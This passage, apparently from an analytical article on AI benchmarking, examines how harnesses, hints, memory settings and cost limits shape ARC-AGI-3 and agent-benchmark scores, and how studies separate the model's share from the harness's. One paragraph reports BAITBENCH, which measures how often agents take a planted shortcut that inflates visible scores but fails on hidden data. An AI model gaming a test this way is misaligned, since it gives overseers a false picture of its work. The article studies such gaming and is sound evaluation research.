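| GLM-5.2 | Seeded by GPT-5.6 (unfinished) | 83.46% |

Only cold runs resemble what the human testers did. In a warm run, the model wrote its entire manual itself, but it is replaying the same game, which no human tester could do. In a seeded run, another model explored the game.

Bedi defends seeded runs by comparing them to apprenticeship, since nobody expects a new employee to work out a company's code from nothing. He also argues that the manuals transfer understanding rather than stored solutions, because Gemini still got stuck on level 6 of the game lf52, which had the most thorough documentation. That failure shows that one manual wasn't enough to win, but it doesn't show what the other manuals contained. The comparison with apprenticeship is fairer, since reading a manual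 and acting on it is a form of in-context adaptation that is valuable at work. But a seeded score should still be labeled when it appears beside cold ones.

The same reasoning applies to a harness that a model refines on public games before the test. The community leaderboard lists a-evolve, a team of agents with nine skills learned from competition logs. The builders may not have written those skills by hand, but the system had been exposed to material from the competition before it played. Chollet treats the developer as part of the system, so a model that does the developer's job should count as part of it too. Such a harness can show developer-aware generalisation only on games unlike those it was refined on.

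momom2 expects the whole question to fade, because developers will train models to build a harness as their first step in any task. In that case, the skill of building harnesses would belong to the model, like its skill at arithmetic. A tester would only have to supply a general workspace and make sure that it starts empty.

### Judging nine common aids

The table applies the five questions to aids that a tester might give a model in ARC-AGI-3. "Content" means the information in the aid rather than the aid's presence, which people nearly always decide on beforehand.

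| Aid | Who supplies the content, and when | Had they seen the games? | Useful elsewhere? | Open to all users? | Did human testers have it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line prompt | Tester, before | Yes, but it contains no hint | Yes, in games | Yes | Yes |
| Worked examples from other games | Tester, before | Yes | In similar games | If published | Partly, from earlier games in the session |
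| Notes the model writes | Model, during | No | Yes | Yes | Memory instead |
| Retained reasoning | Model, during | No | Yes | One provider's users | Memory instead |
| Compaction | Model, during | No | In long tasks | One provider's users | Memory, roughly |
| Code sandbox | Model, during | No, if it starts empty | Yes | Usually | No |
| Hints from seen games | Builder, before | Yes | Rarely | If published | No |
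| Harness written during the test | Model, during | No | The skill is, the files may not be | If the product allows it | No |
| Harness refined on public games | Builder or model, before | Yes | Needs testing | If published | No |

The answers don't add up to a single verdict, because the claims that people make from a score depend on different columns.

For a claim about human-like learning, the columns on the source of the content and on human testers matter most. The one-line prompt, notes, retained reasoning and compaction are acceptable. Hints from games already seen are not, and a harness refined on public games is acceptable only if the hidden games differ enough that the refinement can't help. Worked examples would be fair if people received them too. With a sandbox, or any harness the model writes in one, the test measures learning with a computer instead of learning with one's own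 mind. That is also worth measuring, but the people who set the human baseline didn't have computers.

An aid is acceptable in a comparison of models if each model gets it on equal terms. It is easy to give every model the same sandbox. Retained reasoning is harder to equalise, because one provider may implement it better than another or not offer it at all. Chollet accepts this as long as testers report the settings and the cost. Hints would favour the model that follows instructions better, and so change what the comparison measures, even if every model got the same ones.

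A test of a claim about a product should use the settings the provider gives customers. It should include compaction and a sandbox if customers get them, and exclude a harness refined on ARC games if customers don't get it. The conditions human testers worked under are irrelevant to this kind of claim, because customers don't require a coding agent to work without a computer.

Safety tests that look for the most a model can do should allow almost everything on the list. A person who wants to misuse a model can write hints, refine a harness for months and run the model many times, so leaving these out would make the model look safer than it is. But the test should only include information that a plausible attacker could supply, such as a public attack manual. If an evaluator is testing whether M can help an amateur break into a computer network, and an expert on the evaluation team gives M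 an unpublished insight that is key to the attack, M's success would partly reflect the expert's knowledge.

The same aid can be necessary for testing one claim but invalidate a test of another. Hints from seen games are the clearest example. They invalidate a test of learning, but a safety test without them could miss what a patient attacker would find.

### When an aid moves behind the interface

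ARC Prize expected from the beginning that the line between model and harness would move. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best and most general ideas from harness research will end up behind providers' interfaces, and gives chain of thought as the precedent. Chain of thought began as scaffolding that researchers outside OpenAI built around GPT-3. OpenAI then developed it internally, under the names Q* and Strawberry, and sold it as the model o1. Evaluators counted o1's reasoning as part of the model.

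Retained reasoning and compaction have followed part of this path, since they now count in one of ARC Prize's two conditions, and code execution could be next. Participants in the forum thread asked why a chatbot that runs tools between its replies doesn't count as having a harness. ARC Prize currently switches such tools off, which works only while providers let testers do so.

There is a reasonable case for allowing only scaffolding that sits behind the provider's interface. A provider serves millions of customers with unrelated tasks, so it has little reason to build in an aid that helps only with 64×64 grid games. If it adopts a method for all of them, that is evidence that the method is useful in general, and a harness built for ARC-AGI-3 lacks that evidence.

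That evidence could fail if a provider added a routine that has the model write and search a simulator whenever the input looks like a grid of numbers. Every user could have the routine, and outsiders would see only better answers. Whether it met Chollet's other condition would depend on why the developers built it, which ARC Prize wouldn't know. Such a routine is technically feasible, since Gemini 3 Deep Think could evidently recognise ARC material from the numbers alone.

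A tester who can't see behind a model's interface can still change its inputs. They could present the same games with letters for colours, in a different layout, or as lists of objects, after checking that people find these versions no harder. A general routine should work almost as well on them, but one triggered by ARC's usual format might stop working. The tester could also try the model on unrelated interactive tasks, such as operating an unfamiliar device through text commands. If the model's advantage over its rivals disappears on those tasks, its provider may have moved a specialised harness behind the interface.

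## Separating the model's share from the harness's share

How much an aid helps is a separate question from whether it is fair. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 37 points higher in ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness than in the Standard one, but this is the effect of one change on one model. Another model might gain 5 points or 60 from the same change. To separate the model's contribution from the harness's more generally, researchers have to vary the harness, the model or both under controlled conditions.

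### Removing one component at a time

The simplest design keeps the model and tasks fixed, switches off one part of the harness and compares the scores. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) built a small harness for this purpose in *MedicalHarness*. In one set of tasks, an agent had to resolve insurance denials and review referrals in a web browser. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B completed 44% of these tasks with the full harness. Its success rate fell by 39 points when the researchers switched off the part that summarises old conversation, because the history outgrew the input limit in 67 of 72 runs.

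Such a result is good evidence of what a component does for one model on one kind of task, but it may not apply to other models or tasks. In a test of finding facts in long patient histories, Qwen scored 12 points lower without summaries, while GPT-OSS-120B showed no clear change.

A component also has to operate during the test for its removal to reveal anything. With full-sized context windows, the commercial and open-source harnesses in the study summarised the conversation in only 2–5% of runs, so Wang and colleagues lowered the input limit in their own harness. Their 39-point difference measures how much summaries help when space is short, rather than how much they usually contribute.

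The losses from separate removals don't add up to the value of the whole harness. Suppose a harness keeps both a log and a file of notes, either of which can preserve a rule the model has found. Removing one doesn't lower the score, but removing both might lower it by 20 points. If instead the log is useless without a search tool, removing either the log or the tool lowers the score by the full 20 points, and adding the two losses would count the same benefit twice.

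Researchers can partly avoid this by removing related components together. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a harness for small models that accepts a task as finished only after certain checks pass. Switching off five of its six completion checks lowered the average score by 0.152 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% interval 0.064 to 0.246). This estimates the value of the five checks as a group, but not of any one of them.

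### Locking the harness

A locked-harness design runs every model with the same software, tasks and limits. Examples include ARC Prize's Standard harness and the SEAL scaffold for SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long programming tasks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% with the SEAL scaffold. Differences in software can't explain that range, because all six used the same scaffold.

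The ranking may still change in another harness. Zhang and colleagues cite a case on the same benchmark in which adding a search helper to otherwise identical software reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. A design that keeps the harness fixed can't reveal such reversals or measure how much the harness contributes to the scores.

### Running every model in every harness

A factorial design runs every model in every harness, ideally several times. It needs at least two of each. Researchers can then split each score into five parts:

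score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + run-to-run difference

Wang and colleagues write this as

y = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + ε

The model effect αₘ is a model's average over all harnesses minus the overall average μ. The harness effect βₕ is a harness's average over all models minus μ. The interaction γₘₕ is how much better or worse a particular pair does than these two effects predict. The last term, ε, is the difference between one run and the average for its pair.

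Here is an invented example with two models and two harnesses:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Model B | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| Average | 35 | 65 | 50 |

The models tie on average, so both model effects are zero. Harness 1 is 15 points below the overall average and Harness 2 is 15 above it. If nothing else mattered, both models would score 35 in Harness 1 and 65 in Harness 2. Each actual score differs from its prediction by five points, and this difference is the interaction.

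To turn the effects into shares, we square them and add them up over the four scores:

- Model: 4 × 0² = 0
- Harness: 4 × 15² = 900
- Interaction: 4 × 5² = 100

The total is 1,000, so 90% of the variation belongs to the harness, 10% to the interaction and none to the model.

The choice of model still matters. A leads by 10 points in Harness 1 and B leads by 10 in Harness 2, so two laboratories that each locked a different harness would both find a clear winner but disagree about which model it was. The shares also exaggerate differences in size because they are calculated from squared effects. The harness effect is three times as large as the interaction in points, but its share is nine times as large.

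With only one run per model-harness pair, we couldn't separate the interaction from run-to-run differences. Suppose each pair ran twice and scored five points above its average in one run and five below in the other. The shares would be 82% for the harness, 9% for the interaction and 9% for run-to-run differences.

### About a quarter on medical tasks

*MedicalHarness*, from October 2026, applies this method to five open-weight models in five harnesses, including Codex and Claude Code. Each pair attempted 107 tasks three times, which makes 8,025 runs. The researchers averaged the scores over the tasks of each kind and then calculated the shares:

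| Source of variation | Clinical calculations | Patient histories | Clinical data processing | Browser tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 73% | 47% | 36% | 73% | 58% |
| Harness | 5% | 25% | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| Interaction | 10% | 14% | 14% | 9% | 12% |
| Run to run | 12% | 13% | 40% | 8% | 18% |

Together, the harness and interaction rows account for about a quarter of the variation on average, with 40% for patient histories and 15% for clinical calculations. Luck accounts for an unusually large share of the variation in data processing because the agents rarely succeeded, so a few extra successes could noticeably change a run's average.

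On the calculation and patient-history tasks, the harnesses differed mainly in how often the agent gave an answer. For one model, the share of runs with an answer varied by 54 points across harnesses. When Qwen ran in the ZeroClaw harness, 50 of 96 calculation runs hit the one-hour time limit. On questions that the agent answered in every harness, scores usually varied by only 2 to 6 points.

The scoring rule affects the harness's share too. About one answer in six appeared only in the agent's final message, not in the file the task asked for. Wang and colleagues accepted these answers, but counting only the files would have changed the ranking of the harnesses.

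### The claim that the harness matters more

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues argued that the harness often matters more than the model, though only for long tasks and leading models of similar ability. They reason that a model receives only the context the harness gives it, and that the harness largely determines how an agent recovers from errors. Small failures of this kind can accumulate over a long task.

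Some of their evidence comes from public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in the SEAL scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. That gain of 9.5 points is about twice the range among the six models in SEAL. They also use the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests models in several harnesses. On a small set of programming tasks, it recorded these scores in SWE-Agent, a harness for programming, and in a general-purpose harness:

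| | SWE-Agent | General-purpose harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 34% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 46% | 12% |

By the method above, about 70% of the variation in these four scores comes from the harness and 30% from the model. The interaction is zero because Claude leads by 22 points in both harnesses. The harness can therefore account for more of the variation than the model does without changing how the models rank.

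Zhang and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate large gaps, and the harnesses differ in many ways at once. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues estimated the effects of scaffolding from the same leaderboard, but they write that they lack data detailed enough to separate the components in current systems.

Zhang and colleagues therefore ran their own factorial experiment, with three models, three versions of one harness and 100 programming tasks. Each pair ran twice. The average scores were:

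| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The harness accounts for about 88% of the variation in this table, the model for 3% and their interaction for 9%. In a related measure, Zhang and colleagues compare the variance of each model's scores across harnesses with the variance of each harness's scores across models. On average, the variance across harnesses was 7.8 times as large as the variance across models.

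The harness clearly helped, since every model improved at each step and the two runs gave similar results. But the design favoured a high ratio. The researchers chose models whose scores on a coding leaderboard were within 0.8 points of one another, so the choice of model could account for little of the variation in results. They also made the harnesses very different. The full version compressed the history, retried after a tool failed and checked the result, while the minimal version did none of these. Without the minimal version, the ratio falls from 7.8 to about 3.3.

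In the experiment, the order of two models also reversed in six of nine comparisons between harnesses. Three of those reversals depend on a gap of half a percentage point, or one success in 200 attempts.

The results show that the harness can matter more than the choice between nearly equal models, which is useful to someone choosing among the leading models. This isn't enough to establish that the harness matters more than the model in general, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim their ratio is universal.

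### Why the estimates differ

The model's share depends on how much the models in the study differ. *MedicalHarness* used models of very unequal ability, which increased the model's share. On patient histories, the variance across harnesses was 0.64 times the variance across models with all five models included, but 1.45 times with only the three main models. So even within one experiment, the choice of models can determine whether the model or the harness appears to matter more.

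The choice of harnesses to compare matters in the same way. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared three finished products (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) instead of stripped-down and full versions of one harness. The study ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of fixes to real software, and reran many of the model-harness pairs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses typically changed whether the model passed or failed on 13% of tasks, and rerunning the same harness also changed the result on 13%.

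When results were averaged over the seven models, no harness was reliably better than another on these 45 tasks, but the number of tasks passed ranged from 10 to 38 depending on the model. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points.

Two harnesses can perform equally well on average and still suit different models. On the larger set, OpenCode trailed the other harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, probably because it doesn't continue a reply that hits the output limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. But 45 tasks are too few for fine comparisons. Liu and Han calculate that a test of that size would detect a difference of a dozen points only about half the time.

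Other studies that used established harnesses also found that the choice of harness had a fairly small effect on success. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports differences of 0 to 8 points between harnesses running the same model, although tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compares eight models and four harnesses over many benchmarks and finds that the range of model effects was 5.2 times as large as the range of harness effects.

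A poor connection between a harness and a benchmark can also look like a harness effect. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. The 54-point gap depends on how well the adapter connects the harness to the test, and may have little to do with how well the harness does ordinary work.

### General agent tasks and misbehaviour

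Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested harness effects on general questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. He registered his predictions before collecting the data. Five models answered 139 questions three times in each of three designs:

- In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools.
- In the planner-actor-rater design, the model plays three roles that plan, act and review the work.
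- In the planner-executor design, the model writes a complete plan before it has access to any tools.

Starace correctly predicted that at least one model would show a gap of 10 points or more between its best and worst designs. The largest gap was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, while GPT-5.5 varied by only 6 points on the same questions. Opus, the strongest Anthropic model in the study, gained the most from the structured designs on harder questions, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the design.

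The 28-point gap excludes attempts that failed because of a software fault, and counting them as wrong answers reduces it to 14 points. The ReAct design also had different web tools from the other two, although the original plan was to give all three the same tools. Some of the gap may come from the tools rather than from how the designs organised the work. Starace also switched off the models' reasoning modes to control costs, so the results may overstate how much current models gain from an explicit planning step.

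A harness may affect how well an agent performs without affecting how honestly it works. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents took a planted shortcut in data-modelling tasks. The shortcut raised the visible score but failed on hidden data. They ran GPT-5.4 in Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, then repeated matched runs of both models in OpenCode.

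In OpenCode, GPT-5.4 took the shortcut 4.7 points more often and Sonnet took it 4.2 points less often. Both 95% intervals included zero, so Prasad and colleagues found no significant harness effect. But the interval for GPT-5.4 ran from −3.8 to +13.2 points, so a substantial effect is still possible. The opposite directions could be due to chance or to a real interaction between model and harness, and two models are too few to tell. The result concerns misbehaviour, so it doesn't contradict studies that found harness effects on success.

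### When the harness makes the important decisions

A harness can do so much of the work that differences between models disappear. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, a paper from September, demonstrate this with a test called ComtradeBench. An agent has to download many pages of trade records from an unreliable service, try again after errors, delete duplicates and rows of totals, and submit the cleaned data. The researchers define three levels of scaffolding:

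| Level | What the harness does | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Downloads, retries, cleans and submits the data | Fills in a few fields of a template |
| L1 | Handles the pages and writes the final file | Decides whether to retry or skip after an error |
| L2 | Provides the tools | Everything else |

On a task with duplicate records, seven models submitted identical data at L0, and all got a perfect accuracy score. On the benchmark's published leaderboard, Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script that used no language model scored 96.8. At L2, four models scored 1 for accuracy on the duplicates task, GPT-4o scored 0.4, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.

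The original scoring method hid further differences because it checked the form of a submission but not whether the records were correct, so invented records scored the same as real ones. Correcting the scoring alone wouldn't have separated the models, though, because the L0 harness submitted the same correct data for all of them.

L2 also tests more than decision-making, because the model has to do the mechanical work of writing out the entire cleaned set of records. Llama obtained about 83% of the records at L1 but submitted an empty file at L2, so its zero there doesn't show that it handled errors badly. L1 was meant to isolate the decision about errors, but it failed to separate the models because none of them chose to skip in any of 120 runs.

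Given these levels, a small model share doesn't necessarily mean that the models are similar in ability. If every harness in a study worked like L0, the model's share would be zero even if the models differed greatly in ability. In ARC-AGI-3, a harness that used ordinary code to explore each game and work out its rules could have the same effect.

### What no design settles

Training can make a model depend on a particular harness. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost as much as 29 points in another, while the untuned models varied far less. If model B in the earlier example had trained in Harness 2, its score of 70 would partly reflect that practice. A factorial design would measure how much better B does in Harness 2, but it wouldn't show why. Testing B in an unfamiliar harness as well would be useful, but developers don't always disclose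 which harnesses they used in training.

Testers cannot draw a fair sample of harnesses because no natural population of them exists. In *MedicalHarness*, leaving out ZeroClaw, which had the lowest average on patient histories, would reduce the variance between the harness averages by about 40%. Estimates of interactions are just as sensitive to the selection. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which covers ten models and seven harnesses, estimates that GLM-5.3-Flash scores 4.6 points higher in the harness Goose than their separate effects predict. Leaving a different model, Qwen3.8, out of the calculation reduces that advantage to 1.9 points, even though GLM's scores stay the same.

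There is also no single correct way to divide the credit for an interaction. In the earlier example, going from model A in Harness 1 to model B in Harness 2 raises the score from 40 to 70. If we change the harness first, the score rises by 20 points and the new model adds 10. If we change the model first, the score falls by 10 points and the new harness adds 40. So the harness gets credit for either 20 or 40 points, depending on the order. We can average the two orders and give the harness 30 points and the model none, but this is a bookkeeping rule that adds no information about the cause.

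### A large harness share may not mean human help

The harness share measures how much scores change when the software changes, but not whether people supplied knowledge of the task. Some harnesses supply such knowledge in a general form. Wang and Huang report that a small Gemma model scored 0.821 in their harness and 0.271 in the best alternative. They argue that a small model lacks knowledge of how to carry out a task, such as when its own report of having finished may be wrong, and that the harness has to provide it. In that case, much of the gain comes from knowledge that people built into the harness.

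In other cases, a better harness only removes an obstacle for the model. The Hermes harness normally hides its tools behind a search function. When Wang and colleagues turned the search off, Qwen's success rate on 12 browser tasks rose from 17% to 50%. The change gave the model no information about how to do the tasks. Astra's gain from retained reasoning and compaction is similar, since those settings preserve what the model itself worked out.

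The harness share can also be small even when people have given the model a lot of help. If every harness in a study contains the same hint, the hint raises all the scores without adding to the differences between them.

To measure human help, a tester has to vary the help separately from everything else. Suppose a tester runs model M on hidden games with and without hints about such games, and with and without retained reasoning:

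| | No hints | Hints |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning discarded | 20% | 30% |
| Reasoning retained | 50% | 60% |

The complete table shows that, of the 40 points between the barest harness and the fullest, 30 came from letting M keep its own reasoning and 10 from what people had told it about the games. Comparing only those two harnesses would attribute all 40 points to the harness.

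## Writing the scoring rule and reading a result

A tester who knows how much hints and memory add to a score still has to decide which of them the published score will include. If M scores 20% in the barest harness and 60% in the fullest, both numbers are correct. The scoring rule determines which one appears on the leaderboard and influences what developers work on next.

### Ways to treat scaffolding

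A test can forbid scaffolding, give every model the same harness, list scaffolded systems in a separate table, charge for scaffolding through a cost limit, or make builders finish their harness without seeing the test tasks. ARC Prize uses versions of all five, spread over three tracks. For ARC-AGI-3 they look like this:

| | Verified (commercial models) | Community | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
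| Games | Semi-private | Public | Hidden |
| Who reports the score | ARC Prize | The builder | The organisers |
| Harness | Standard or Provider Adapter | Any "general purpose" harness | Any that runs offline |
| Limit | $10,000 per run | None stated | One graphics processor, nine hours |

Forbidding scaffolding encourages developers to improve the model itself. ARC Prize forbids it for the grid puzzles. A game needs some software to carry out the moves, so there a tester can forbid only tools and hints. Developers can get around a ban by training the model to do what a harness used to do, or by running a hidden program behind the interface. ARC Prize leaves tools off in its configuration files, but this affects only tools that the provider lets customers turn off.

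Giving every model the same harness favours models that suit it. The Standard harness, for example, favours models that write thorough notes. ARC Prize publishes its code, so a developer could train a model on thousands of games played in this harness without breaking any rule. The model would do well on the leaderboard and perhaps worse in other software.

A model can also do much better in its own developer's harness. Zhang and colleagues collected figures in which xAI's Grok 4 solved 58.6% of a set of programming tasks in the SWE-agent harness and 72–75% in xAI's own. They accept a fixed harness as one valid design, but they ask testers to disclose their harness, not to agree on a single one. A tester could make practice on any one harness less useful by keeping several equally minimal harnesses and not announcing which it will use next.

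A separate table lets builders compete without mixing their scores with those of bare models. ARC Prize requires entries on its Community Leaderboard to be general purpose and reproducible, but reviews them only lightly. Builders report their own ARC-AGI-3 scores there, on public games that they can tune on for as long as they like.

The "general purpose" condition doesn't prevent this. Even ARC Prize's deliberately handcrafted Human Intelligence Harness is in the table, at 95.3%. The foundation also adapted the OpenClaw harness to the games and gave it memory and code execution, and that entry scores 5.2%. The table has no column for the model, so readers can't tell how much of the difference comes from the harness. The Decoder reports that the foundation warns against treating community scores as evidence of progress towards AGI, but a builder can still advertise "99.9% on ARC-AGI-3" without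 naming the table.

A scoring rule that counts cost rewards systems that need little computing during the test. For an earlier contest, ARC Prize gave each entry $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents per puzzle. Chollet and colleagues put the 2025 winner's cost at 20 cents per puzzle. Without a limit, entrants can raise their scores by spending more on computing. In ARC Prize's 2024 test of o3, the model scored 12 points higher with 1,024 samples per puzzle than with 6, using 172 times the computing.

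A builder can get around a cost limit by spending the money before the test, since ARC Prize's policy sets no limit on the cost of training. Suppose builder A spends $100 per game during the test, while builder B spends $1 million beforehand on generated games and then $1 per game during the test. B's system looks a hundred times as efficient, although much less of its learning happened during the test.

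A test comes closest to measuring developer-aware generalisation when builders must finish their systems without seeing the test tasks. In the competition, an entry plays hidden games offline, so nobody can add a hint after it encounters them. But builders can still use their scores to learn which of their versions did better. In 2025, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries, about ten per team. ARC Prize limits the benefit of this feedback by using a separate private set for the final ranking.

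The 2026 results may show why this is necessary. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a submission that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. Tufa Labs won with 72.56% in the final results, which ARC Prize released on 4 December, so no entry in the final ranking matched Frieder's earlier score. Teams that kept the versions that did well on the public leaderboard would see a drop like this, though the final games may also have been harder.

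### What a report has to disclose

Since builders can get around every one of these rules, readers need enough detail to judge a score for themselves. A report on an adaptation test should give:

- The full prompt, and how many versions the tester tried.
- The memory handling: what the harness keeps, summarises or deletes during a game, and whether anything carries over to another game or another run.
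- The tools. More tools can hurt as well as help: Zhang and colleagues cite an agent whose success rate rose from 80% to 100% when its developers cut its tools from 15 to 2.
- The task set, with the number of tasks and whether the model or its builders could have seen them.
- The number of runs per task, and how much the results varied.
- Any selection among runs. This includes discarded runs, reruns of games that went badly (as in an early version of Schema's result), and the choice of the best reasoning setting.
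- The cost, in total and per task, and the prices behind it.
- Who built the harness, and which tasks they had seen by then.

Most of this takes very little space. Agno's *ARC-AGI Arcade*, a page from a company that makes agent software, explains in three short disclaimers that its scores come from the public games, that the 100% runs were warm, and that GPT-5.6's knowledge seeded the Gemini run. Without them, a reader would take the 100% for a first attempt at unfamiliar games.

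A tester can disclose just as briefly that it ran only some of the available settings. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that the foundation tested the model on ARC-AGI-3 at only one reasoning setting because time was short. The foundation's policy also commits it to giving a similar explanation whenever it leaves a setting out.

A report that claims in-context adaptation also has to state whether the weights changed. Frieder trained no weights on the test games. The system learned by testing guesses with short series of moves and writing confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files. But after six of the nine hours, one ARC-AGI-3 submission switched to a second set of weights, trained earlier by reinforcement learning. If its play improved at that point, the new weights could be the cause, and a learning curve alone wouldn't show this. The Community Leaderboard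 also lists an agent with "continual-learning weights carried across games and levels", at 63.1%, in the same column as agents whose weights stay fixed.

### GPT-6 Astra's twelve runs

ARC Prize's September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra supplies most of these details, so readers can check the headline numbers. In each harness, ARC Prize ran the model on the 55 semi-private games at six reasoning settings, which control how much the model reasons before it replies. The foundation's policy is to run each combination once.

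| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,166 | $21,298 |
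| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best in each column and come from different settings. Their 37-point gap understates how much the harness mattered at most settings. When the setting is the same, the harness makes a difference of 36 to 81 points, with an average of 54.

Picking the best of several single runs tends to inflate a score. If six settings were equally good and chance typically moved each result by five points, the best result would come out about six points too high. This inflation can hardly matter for the Provider Adapter harness, where all six scores are within 3.2 points of each other and average 98.3%. The Standard harness's 62.7% is less certain. Its scores rise steadily from the low setting to the maximum, so the maximum is probably the best setting, but a second run could easily differ by several points.

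TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning set to none, 34 points above its best Standard score. So changing the harness raised Astra's score more than any amount of extra reasoning did in the Standard harness.

In the Standard harness, the model scored twice as high with no reasoning (35.2%) as with low reasoning (17.5%). Chance may partly explain the difference. With its private reasoning switched off, the model may also work things out in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. At the low setting, it may do that work in private and lose it after each move. ARC Prize doesn't offer an explanation, but a tester could check the second one by comparing the length and content of the visible replies at the two settings.

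Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels. This figure comes from the run that scored 98.6%, which used the maximum setting in the Provider Adapter harness, not from the 99.9% run. The figure doesn't mean that Astra beat 96% of people. The baseline is the median among people who finished a level, so Astra could beat it and still use more actions than almost half of them.

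The Provider Adapter harness's 49% reduction in tokens needs to be read with similar care. It covers only the 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting that Astra solved in both harnesses, about a third of the 480 possible combinations across the public and semi-private games and six settings. The reduction may have been quite different on the rest.

### Which scores can be compared

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists Astra's 99.9% in the same table row as 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. A footnote says that Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness with two changed settings, but does not mention that the other two models ran without those settings.

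| Scores | Games | Harness | What the difference reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra 62.7%, Sol 7.8% | Same | Same | The models, in the Standard harness |
| Astra 54.8%, Opus 5 30.2% | Same | Same | The models, each at its "high" setting |
| Astra 98.6%, Astra 62.7% | Same | Different | The harness, at maximum reasoning |
| Astra 99.9%, Sol 7.8% | Same | Different | The model and the harness together |
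| Astra 99.9%, Sol 38.3% | Different | Similar | The models, if the games are about equally hard |

The valid comparison with Sol is 62.7% against 7.8%, a lead of 55 points instead of 92. TNW admits that its own launch coverage used the wrong pair of scores. A better example for reporters is *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026), which gives both scores and both harnesses in its first two sentences.

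Astra's lead doesn't depend on the choice of the Standard harness. Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with retained reasoning and compaction, according to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*. Nobody has published a semi-private score for Sol under those conditions. If that score were close to 38%, Astra would lead by about 60 points in that kind of harness too.

The fairest comparison for Opus 5 is with Astra's 54.8% at the high setting, because ARC Prize tested Opus 5 only at that setting. Comparing Opus 5's one score with the best of Astra's six would give Astra five extra chances. Using the high setting for both reduces Astra's lead from 32 points to 25, though the two companies may mean different amounts of reasoning by "high".

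A buyer who wants to know how the product performs should start with the 99.9%. TNW objects that an assembled system earned that score, while OpenAI sells a model. But TNW also acknowledges that any developer can use the same documented features, so OpenAI does in effect sell the ingredients of that system. For a buyer of Codex, the Provider Adapter score is only an approximation, because it comes from a system that uses compaction, which repeatedly compresses everything into one summary. OpenAI planned to make Astra keep notes and search its earlier context by default in Codex instead.

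### Runs that cost more than the limit

The twelve Astra runs cost about $358,500 in total, and each exceeded the testing policy's $10,000 limit for a semi-private run. When ARC Prize added the Provider Adapter harness to its leaderboard notes, it left in the promise that only systems costing less than $10,000 would appear.

ARC Prize hasn't published a reason for the exception. Its report on Astra lists the costs without mentioning the limit, and neither the policy nor the leaderboard notes provide for exceptions.

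Two explanations are plausible. The limit may be out of date, because it dates from the grid puzzles, and the foundation's paper on ARC-AGI-3 estimated that a full test of a leading model could cost tens of thousands of dollars. Or the foundation may apply the limit to its own spending. ARC Prize calculates costs from retail prices but accepts free credits from AI companies, so a run listed at $26,098 may have cost it much less. Either practice would be reasonable if the policy described it.

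The unexplained exception still makes the rule unfair. In 2024, the limit kept o3's higher score off the public leaderboard. Open-source builders who want ARC Prize to verify their systems must still keep runtime costs under $10,000. One community system, DreamTeam, cost $18,000 for the 25 public games and would presumably not qualify, although it cost less than most of the Astra runs. A tester who wants to allow expensive runs could drop the limit and compare scores at several fixed budgets, so that the same condition applies to everyone.

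### What Astra's result shows about adaptation

Astra worked out the rules of nearly every semi-private game and applied them in fewer moves than a typical successful player. The Provider Adapter harness supplied no rules or hints, so the content of that learning came from the model. It's hard to get close to 100% by blind search because the score penalises wasted actions heavily.

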